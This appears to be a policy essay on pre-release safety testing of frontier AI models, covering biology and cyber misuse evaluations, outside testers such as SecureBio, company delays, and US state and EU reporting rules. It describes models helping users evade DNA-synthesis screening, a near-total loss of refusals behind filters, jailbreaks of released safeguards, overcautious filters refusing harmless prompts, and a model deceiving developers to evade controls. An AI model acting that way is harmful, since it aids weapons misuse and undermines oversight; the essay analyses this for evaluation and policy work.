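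*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reported a much larger effect. The researchers tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that required only a computer, and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better still alone, so the novices were not using their full capabilities.

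The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer technology cannot explain the gap. Most likely, AI helped people a great deal with finding and applying knowledge, but much less with using it to get laboratory results. Someone who saw only the fourfold figure would probably overestimate the danger from a novice in mid-2025. The comparison is rough, though, because only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems in the second study, and everyone knew when they had access to AI.

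Neither study is a good guide to current models. Most of the laboratory trial used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By December 2026, o3 and Opus 4 were more than a year and a half old. Newer models could well avoid some of their failures, such as giving the wrong DNA sequence. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. They also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, which a real attacker would have to do.

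A trial like this takes too much time and work to repeat for every model. Participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 in November. SecureBio had under three weeks between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which was enough for question sets, multi-step tasks, refusal tests and questioning by its virologists. The decision to release a model therefore depends mainly on these quicker tests, while the best evidence of how much models help people comes from models that have already been replaced.

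### With and without safeguards

OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. Some had all the protections that the public version would have, while others lacked the separate filters that check for dangerous biology requests. One version, which OpenAI never released, also lacked the refusals normally trained into the model.

One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model can help someone get around the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% and refused nothing, while the versions with full protection refused every request.

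Each result would be misleading without the other. A reader who saw only the 69.8% might conclude that OpenAI was offering the public a tool for defeating those checks. The refusals alone could make the model seem harmless, when its safety depended on the safeguards continuing to work. The 69.8% would be the relevant result if an attacker tricked the model into answering, or stole its weights and removed the refusals. It is also the more important result for a model whose weights anyone can download.

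Legitimate organisations, as well as criminals, may get a less protected model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing medical research or defending computer systems can apply for Mythos. Testing only Fable would reveal little about what one of those organisations, or a dishonest employee there, could do with Mythos.

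Testing the layers separately also shows whether one would hold if another failed. With only the filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused just 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test. A test of the complete product could not have revealed this weakness, because the filters blocked everything. OpenAI corrected it before release.

Refusals also make ability harder to score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 36% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if they are excluded. SecureBio excludes them when it measures knowledge, because counting them as wrong would make a cautious model look ignorant. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one of their long virology tasks. Both methods are defensible, but readers comparing scores from two laboratories need to know which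 method each used.

A refusal rate should also be reported with the share of safe prompts the model answers, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score and be useless to biologists. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%.

### From "it can" to "we cannot rule it out"

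A company makes a decision by comparing test results with its capability thresholds, the danger levels it set in advance. Anthropic explains its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

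No inexpensive test can measure either of these directly, and the tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through that work, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to, as the two studies of novices show. So once a model does well on the tests, the company can no longer use them as evidence that the model is safe, but it still has no proof that the model is dangerous.

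This began in 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed extra safeguards. In June, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI warned that some successors of o3 would probably reach its High level for biology, and that without protections they could give novices real help. A month later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company had decided to "treat" that product as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said it would also treat three more models as High, for both biology and cybersecurity.

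A company can treat a model as dangerous, and choose safeguards accordingly, without knowing whether the model has the ability in question. In 2026, for example, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. But the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

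I think this precaution is sensible, since a company that waited for proof might be waiting for an attack.

It does make the label less informative. OpenAI put the ChatGPT agent of July 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra of November 2026 at the same High level for biology, so the label doesn't show how much changed in the sixteen months between them.

Anthropic seems to apply a different standard of proof at the higher biological threshold, CB-2. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). These verdicts would be hard to justify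 if Anthropic had to rule out CB-2 with confidence, so it appears to be asking whether the model is more likely to be above or below the threshold.

A reasonable argument for the looser standard is that nobody can prove a model will never help an expert invent something, so a strict rule could keep useful models off the market indefinitely. But the harm at this level is also the worst, which is a reason to demand more certainty. Companies should at least state which standard they are applying, because "not reached" could mean that the ability is clearly absent or that staff disagreed about whether the model had it.

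OpenAI faces the same difficulty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card passages in which the company rated GPT-6.2 as High for biology, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on system cards, doubted that the models deserved the Critical label but was "not so confident that they don't".

Cybersecurity has produced firmer answers. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. After GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". By September 2026, its system card for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-6.2 received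 the same rating in November.

OpenAI could be more definite about cybersecurity because testers can run exploit code on an isolated machine and see whether it works, while no one can do the equivalent with a biological weapon. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working code to exploit them.

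OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity also avoids the problem of baselines, because it concerns what the model can do alone. A model that made skilled hackers ten times as productive, but needed their guidance throughout, could therefore fall short of Critical and still cause enormous damage. OpenAI would have to deal with it under the lower High threshold.

### When models outgrow the tests

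A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A later model could be far more dangerous and get the same score.

A test can lose much of its value before that point. The Virology Capabilities Test still has room above 61%, but models passed the human experts long ago, and there is no agreed score above the experts' that marks greater danger. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test and lower on two of SecureBio's other tests, and it is hard to say what these differences mean for an attacker.

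Evaluators can respond by writing harder tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, so that test can still register improvement. SecureBio now uses a second version of the virology test that makes it harder for models to find the answer by a shortcut. But a new test has no track record, and someone has to decide what score should cause alarm. OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift on the simulated laboratory exercise. The exercise may be more realistic than a question set, but no result on it would currently require OpenAI to do anything.

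Companies also rely more on judgement. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The model had saturated many of Anthropic's tests, and the company relied partly on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes. Verdicts from before and after that change may not be directly comparable.

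Experts can consider things that scores miss, such as whether a novice would notice a model's mistakes. But outsiders cannot repeat an internal discussion the way they can repeat a question set and check the score. New laboratory trials with current models would help, even if the results came too late for any particular release. They would show how scores on the newer tests relate to what people manage to do in practice, and help companies decide which scores should worry them.

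## What testing has caught before release

Since 2025, developers have reported several cases in which an assessment led them to strengthen a model's protections, restrict who could use it or postpone its launch. In some, testers found something that earlier models gave no reason to expect. In others, the company had anticipated the danger for months, and the assessment mainly affected when it acted.

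The public record is skewed because companies like to publicise dangers that they found and dealt with, but have little reason to disclose those they accepted. Staff probably also correct many faults before anyone outside sees the model. The known cases can therefore show what kinds of problem an assessment can catch, but not how often it catches them.

### A safeguard that disappeared from GPT-6.2 Astra

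The clearest example is the work that SecureBio did on GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model | 22 days before release |
| 30 October | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings | 18 days before |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 days before |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 days before |
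| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary | 15 days after release |

SecureBio's main finding was that the early version refused just 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test when only its filters were off. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request under the same conditions.

In some cases the model replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio thought this reduced the direct risk, but noted that a user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous version.

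OpenAI heard about the problem four days after SecureBio got access. A week later, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request even with the filters off. Ordinary users would probably never have noticed the fault behind the filters, but SecureBio considered it the most consequential finding of the assessment, because attackers may get past the filters and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

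This risk was not obvious, because anyone predicting from earlier models would have expected the new one to refuse. The danger was familiar, but one of the protections against it had almost vanished. Measuring the model's ability at the task would not have revealed the problem either, because that ability had hardly changed. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored three percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra.

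OpenAI might well have found the fault on its own, since it runs its own tests and this was an early version. The change was easy for SecureBio to spot because it had run the same test on previous models. If neither had caught it, attackers who had defeated the filters might have been the next to find it.

It is harder to judge whether this timetable would be long enough if testing found a more serious problem. Developers can change a model's refusals fairly quickly with further training, and OpenAI did so within a week. Removing a dangerous ability would be much harder, and four days between the final report and the release would leave little time to try.

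The evidence that the repair worked is also rather narrow. The updated version refused every request in the benchmark that had exposed the problem, but by then OpenAI knew which kind of request the earlier version had failed to refuse. A model can learn to refuse one kind of request and still help with a closely related one.

### Claude Opus 4 and protection without proof

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard. At the previous level, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected their weights against opportunistic theft. Level 3 requires stronger defences against misuse and theft by sophisticated non-state attackers.

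Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply the stronger standard if a model reached a danger threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic applied the standard to Opus 4 for the second reason.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the standard even though its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it, because it expected that models in the near future might. OpenAI had given a similar warning about its own models in April. The assessment of Opus 4 confirmed a trend that at least two companies had already recognised, and helped Anthropic decide when to act on it.

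The trend would have become clear anyway as models improved. But without a rule about uncertain results, a company might have put off the expense of stronger safeguards for another model or two. Anthropic's foresight gave the public little early warning, since the company published its decision along with the model.

A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, suggests that the immediate danger from novices may have been modest. The trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong to act, but Opus 4 is not a confirmed case of testing catching a danger, because nobody has shown that the danger existed.

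OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent two months later also followed a forecast. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company's approach as "thoughtful" and "proactive". "Proactive" is a fair description, so the case is weak evidence that assessments reveal dangers nobody expected.

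### Mythos and thousands of unknown flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not going to release to the public. Anthropic reported that the model, though general-purpose, had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker does not yet know about. According to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026), they included some in every major operating system and web browser.

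Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing such flaws before attackers could use them, and committed $100 million in credits to cover their use of it. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes.

The partners got a less restricted model than the public would have had. *Project Glasswing*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's documents, explains that filters monitored these partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. Security researchers need this freedom because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same work as finding one to exploit it. Preventing misuse depended mainly on choosing the partners well, since Anthropic might have noticed misuse but the filters would not have stopped it.

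Every major developer already listed cyberattacks as a danger, but Mythos Preview's hacking ability was unexpectedly strong. The model appeared only two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. Because it had saturated the standard hacking tests, Anthropic learned more by having it look for flaws in real software. This assessment revealed that the model could find thousands of serious flaws in software that experts had examined for years. People who followed the trend would have predicted a better hacking model, but probably not one this capable.

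Some people doubted the announcement at first. InfoQ (2026) described an online discussion about whether it was hype or marketing, in which people recalled GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI had withheld over safety concerns. The suspicion was reasonable, since a company can attract attention by announcing a product too powerful to sell. Mythos Preview was also expensive, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and keeping an expensive model from the general public costs a company less than withholding a cheap one.

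The hype explanation became much less plausible over the summer, as OpenAI approached the same point with GPT-6 Astra. In August, while still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level, OpenAI expanded its tests of the safeguards and its own security. On 1 September it announced the Critical rating, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards before release.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. It also checked that jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked. A strong result on hacking was no surprise after Mythos, so the assessment of Astra mostly confirmed a trend. But OpenAI gave the public some warning of the danger before releasing the model.

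Anthropic's assessment of Mythos gave defenders a head start. If Anthropic had released the model without testing its hacking ability, attackers and defenders would have discovered it at about the same time, and defenders usually need longer because they have to write a fix and get people to install it. The model's abilities would have come to light even without the assessment. Willison expected other models to catch up before long, and OpenAI's designation of Astra followed in less than five months.

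After restricting the first model, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the general public with strong safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* judged the cautious roll-out justified, but reported that someone had apparently got around the safeguards soon after release. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less protected counterpart, Mythos 5. Correctly identifying the dangerous ability did not guarantee that Anthropic could protect a public version against people determined to misuse it.

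### Three delays at Anthropic

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays. In the best known, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Some news reports were wrong about what was delayed. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) connected the six weeks to the release of a finished model.

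Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, as a precaution based on what it expects of future models. No assessment of the model can have caused the delay, because there is no model to test before pretraining starts. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it either. Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

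The other two delays involved existing models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described both delays in a passage that Johnson quotes, without naming the models or giving any test results.

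The pause over the classifiers is the most relevant to misuse. Anthropic examined a safeguard, found it was not good enough and postponed launches, which is how an assessment is supposed to work. But Amodei's wording suggests that the classifiers had fallen behind what a stronger model needs, which the company could have anticipated, rather than unexpectedly getting worse. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was or what would have been good enough. If Anthropic had gone ahead, the weakness would probably have become public through jailbreaks, as apparently happened with Fable 5.

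Limiting internal use may have been just as important. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the same third-party digest. That was six weeks before the public announcement. An assessment that finishes just before release may come too late for risks that arise within the company.

Amodei described the delays to release and internal use as costly, and there is some reason to believe him. He noted that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a typical lead. But he expected Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to recover part of the lost time. Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's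 trading does not show what the delay will cost, but a reputation for caution may be worth something to the company. That would be good for safety if it encouraged real caution, but it would also give companies a reason to present ordinary scheduling decisions as safety measures.

### What outside testers add

GPT-6.2 Astra is the only one of these cases with a public account of an outside organisation finding a particular fault and then testing the repair. Expertise is part of the reason. SecureBio's virologists questioned the model themselves as well as running standard tests, so they could follow up suspicious answers. A large developer can hire virologists too, but good ones are scarce, and an outside group can apply what it learns from one company's model to another's.

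Outside testers can also compare models from different companies on equal terms. A developer can run its tests on a rival's public product, but it does not normally have access to the rival's unreleased versions that lack safeguards. SecureBio tests models from many companies and keeps the results, so it could compare GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessors and competitors.

Independence matters most when the results are unwelcome. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and published its own account. SecureBio says all its work follows AEF-1, a shared standard for independent assessments. Its reports include findings that a developer would probably prefer not to advertise, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's low refusal rate. Company staff may be equally honest, but they have to report bad news to colleagues working towards a launch date.

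All of this testing depends on access to versions of the model without some or all of the safeguards. Sharing these versions is dangerous because anyone who stole access to one would have a much more useful tool than the public model. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to share them with only a few organisations, but this also limits how many people can look for faults.

### What limits outside testers

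Time is the most obvious limit on testing. SecureBio had only seven days with the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report. It had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and found that the model beat the human experts on every test of knowledge, but called its results on longer tasks less conclusive. A week is too short for an expert to try to develop a difficult idea with the model's help.

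Testers may also be examining a different version from the one released. Developers keep working on a model while outsiders test it, which let OpenAI repair the refusals before launch, but it also means that a reassuring result from the first week may not hold for the released version. The test configuration can differ from the public one too. OpenAI switched off the biological filters on both versions of GPT-5.5 throughout SecureBio's assessment, so the tests could not measure how well the public product would block an attacker.

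Even a perfect test of the launch version can go out of date, because companies adjust their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, from harmless to extremely dangerous, that SecureBio now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November, most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. This may have been a sensible correction of an overcautious filter, but similar changes could also weaken a protection. A report written before launch would not cover either kind of change.

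The most basic limit on outside testing is that it requires the developer's consent. OpenAI decided when SecureBio could start, which versions it received and how long it had before the launch. SecureBio could report a fault but could not require a fix or delay the release. A tester that depends on invitations also has some reason to avoid displeasing the developer. SecureBio's published criticisms suggest that it has resisted this pressure, but there are no pre-release reports from testers that a developer chose not to invite.

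In September 2026, Anthropic gave METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture permanent access to the company, which Amodei calls "employee-like access" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This could solve much of the problem with time and versions. An evaluator who follows a model through its development might notice, weeks before a launch candidate exists, that the model has stopped refusing a request, and could also examine risks from internal use.

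Embedding outside evaluators still depends on the developer's consent. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to this "voluntarily and unilaterally", and proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators along with requirements for testing and auditing. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developers most willing to admit outsiders may be the ones with the least to hide, and evaluators cannot find faults in models they cannot access.

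## What regulators are told, and when

Reporting laws apply even to developers that would never invite an outside tester. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to take effect in January 2027. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code promise to give the AI Office far more detail than any of the three states will get. The US and UK governments instead test some models themselves, if the developer agrees.

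Officials can influence a release only if they hear about a problem beforehand, and they can have very little time to act. SecureBio told OpenAI about the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 30 October 2026, and OpenAI released a corrected version on 17 November. If the company had ignored the warning, officials would have had at most 18 days to find out and object.

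### California

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish some information and send other information to the state in confidence (California, 2025, Business and Professions Code section 22757.12).

The public part is a transparency report, which a developer must post on its website "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that includes all this information.

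Every three months, a large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. The developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company notifies Cal OES in writing. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists only two kinds of submission: these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents.

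Neither of them covers whether a stranger could use a new model to build a weapon. The developer puts its findings on that in the public report, which it can post at launch. The state may therefore learn about a misuse risk no earlier than the public does, including people who might exploit it. Under SB 53 alone, California might not have learned about the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra until 17 November. It might not have learned about it even then, because a company that only has to summarise its results could reasonably leave out a fault it has already repaired.

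California will sometimes find out sooner. Giving selected customers access to a model probably counts as deployment, so the report comes earlier when a release is staged. Giving evaluators access for testing does not count, so a developer can do that without publishing anything. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview when it offered the model to a few partners, so officials could read about its hacking ability while most people still had no access to the model.

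The quarterly summaries may also contain hints about unreleased models, since a model that is good at hacking is a risk inside the company too. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it on 7 April 2026. If a summary was due at the end of March, Cal OES could have read about the model a week before the public. But this depends on timing. If staff started using a model on 1 April and the company released it on 15 May, customers would have it for more than six weeks before a summary due on 30 June.

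Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The section does not require them to send that version to the state, so on misuse Cal OES will normally have the same redacted summary as everyone else.

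California already has a safer way to receive such material. Its Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from disclosure under the state's Public Records Act. Legislators could have had full misuse assessments submitted the same way but did not.

Developers do not have to file an incident report when a test shows that a model could help make a weapon, because most of the statutory definition of an incident covers harm that has already happened, such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count as an incident, even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

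A reasonable argument for making developers report to the public instead of to officials is that independent virologists and security researchers could read the reports, and some would understand them better than an emergency-management office would. The argument is weakest for biology, where the most important findings are often ones that nobody should publish.

Receiving reports earlier would also be of limited use to California under its current law, SB 53. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a report or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the law gives officials no power to delay the release of a model that its developer has honestly described as dangerous.

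### New York and Illinois

New York came close to giving its officials that power. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required a yearly outside audit. Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act, and the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 contains neither rule.

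From 1 January 2027, New York will instead require much the same documents as California: a public report by the time of launch and a confidential summary on internal use every three months. These will leave the same gap on misuse by outsiders. However, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can make regulations, which may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". Cal OES has no similar power, but the New York office could probably close the gap by requiring misuse assessments before release, without a new law.

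The other differences matter less for early warning:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Large developers must register with the office, pay towards its costs and disclose certain owners.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.
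- The office can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government agencies.

New York was still setting up its enforcement in the autumn of 2026. The state's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for developers, and on 17 November the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). An office this new will find it hard to judge a technical assessment in the days before a launch, even if it writes a rule entitling it to see one.

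Sharing reports between states might help, because the states would not each need their own team of specialists. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. But the states could share only what developers send them, which for now excludes misuse assessments.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Illinois's law passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, and its duties begin in stages in 2027 and 2028. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency, which also handles homeland security. Illinois copied California's timing for public reports and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

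The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the kind of audit that New York had dropped. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can see the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

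An auditor could therefore discover that a company had redacted something important or skipped a test it had promised to run, which is better than asking the public to trust a summary. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether a particular model is dangerous. The audit is also annual, and the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. A model could be tested, released and replaced between two audits. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months in 2026.

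### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Office gets the fullest documents. Under the code of practice published by the European Commission, a company must prepare a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report includes:

- a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, how the company decided to go ahead, and what could happen to undermine that case;
- all test results that bear on the risks, with an account of how staff drew out the model's abilities and how its scores compare with those of people;
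- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- an outline of how the company means to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ from it, and what new safeguards they will have.

The examples let officials examine the evidence behind a score. They might see, for instance, that a model scored low on a biology test because it refused to answer questions, not because it lacked the knowledge. But if a safeguard fails 2% of the time, five random examples have only about a 10% chance of including a failure, so the right to ask for more may be more useful than the original five.

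The AI Office can learn from the outlook about a danger before the model exists. Companies must also estimate in their safety frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. None of the state laws requires such a forecast. It could show officials that a company expected its next model to be much better at hacking, but it would not reveal an unexpected fault, such as the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

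Companies must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact it only if national security laws require them to, while a Californian report can also leave out trade secrets. Companies have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The EU therefore gives officials full information but guarantees little to the public, which is roughly the opposite of California's approach.

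A company can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report immediately and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the overall risks, but it can leave out the full test results and the examples. Officials could therefore have the company's conclusion up to three weeks before they have most of the evidence for it. A company that put a model on the EU market on 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, could send the full report as late as 8 December.

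The company must approve its general safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approval. The office should therefore receive it about a week before launch at the latest. The framework explains how the company assesses risks in general, but not what it found in the new model.

The EU code is stricter than SB 53 about changes after launch. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for safety, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on the market. In California, a new report is due only after a "substantial" modification, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. The EU code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions,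 though leading developers now replace their models so quickly that this deadline may seldom matter.

Signatories also report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

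### What the AI Office can do with a report

The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

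These powers go well beyond those of any American state, but a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch. If it files its report on launch day, customers can use the model before officials have read the report. A recall could still cut off access to a model that runs on the company's own servers, but if the weights are downloadable, a report on release day comes too late because a recall can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

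The AI Office also needs enough specialists to interpret the results, or more detailed reports will mostly add to its backlog. When the code came out, its chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit expanded to 100 staff, and they wanted the Commission to recruit specialists faster and pay them more.

### Governments that test models themselves

The voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 gives officials up to 30 days with a model before release. That is longer than the 22 days between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's launch. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons that no outside group has. If they had tested early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, they could have found the missing refusals without waiting for OpenAI to report them.

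The weakness of the review is that a developer may decline it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so it may also be hard for outsiders to learn from the review. They cannot tell which models officials have tested, whether developers also hand over their own assessments, or what level of danger would lead officials to object.

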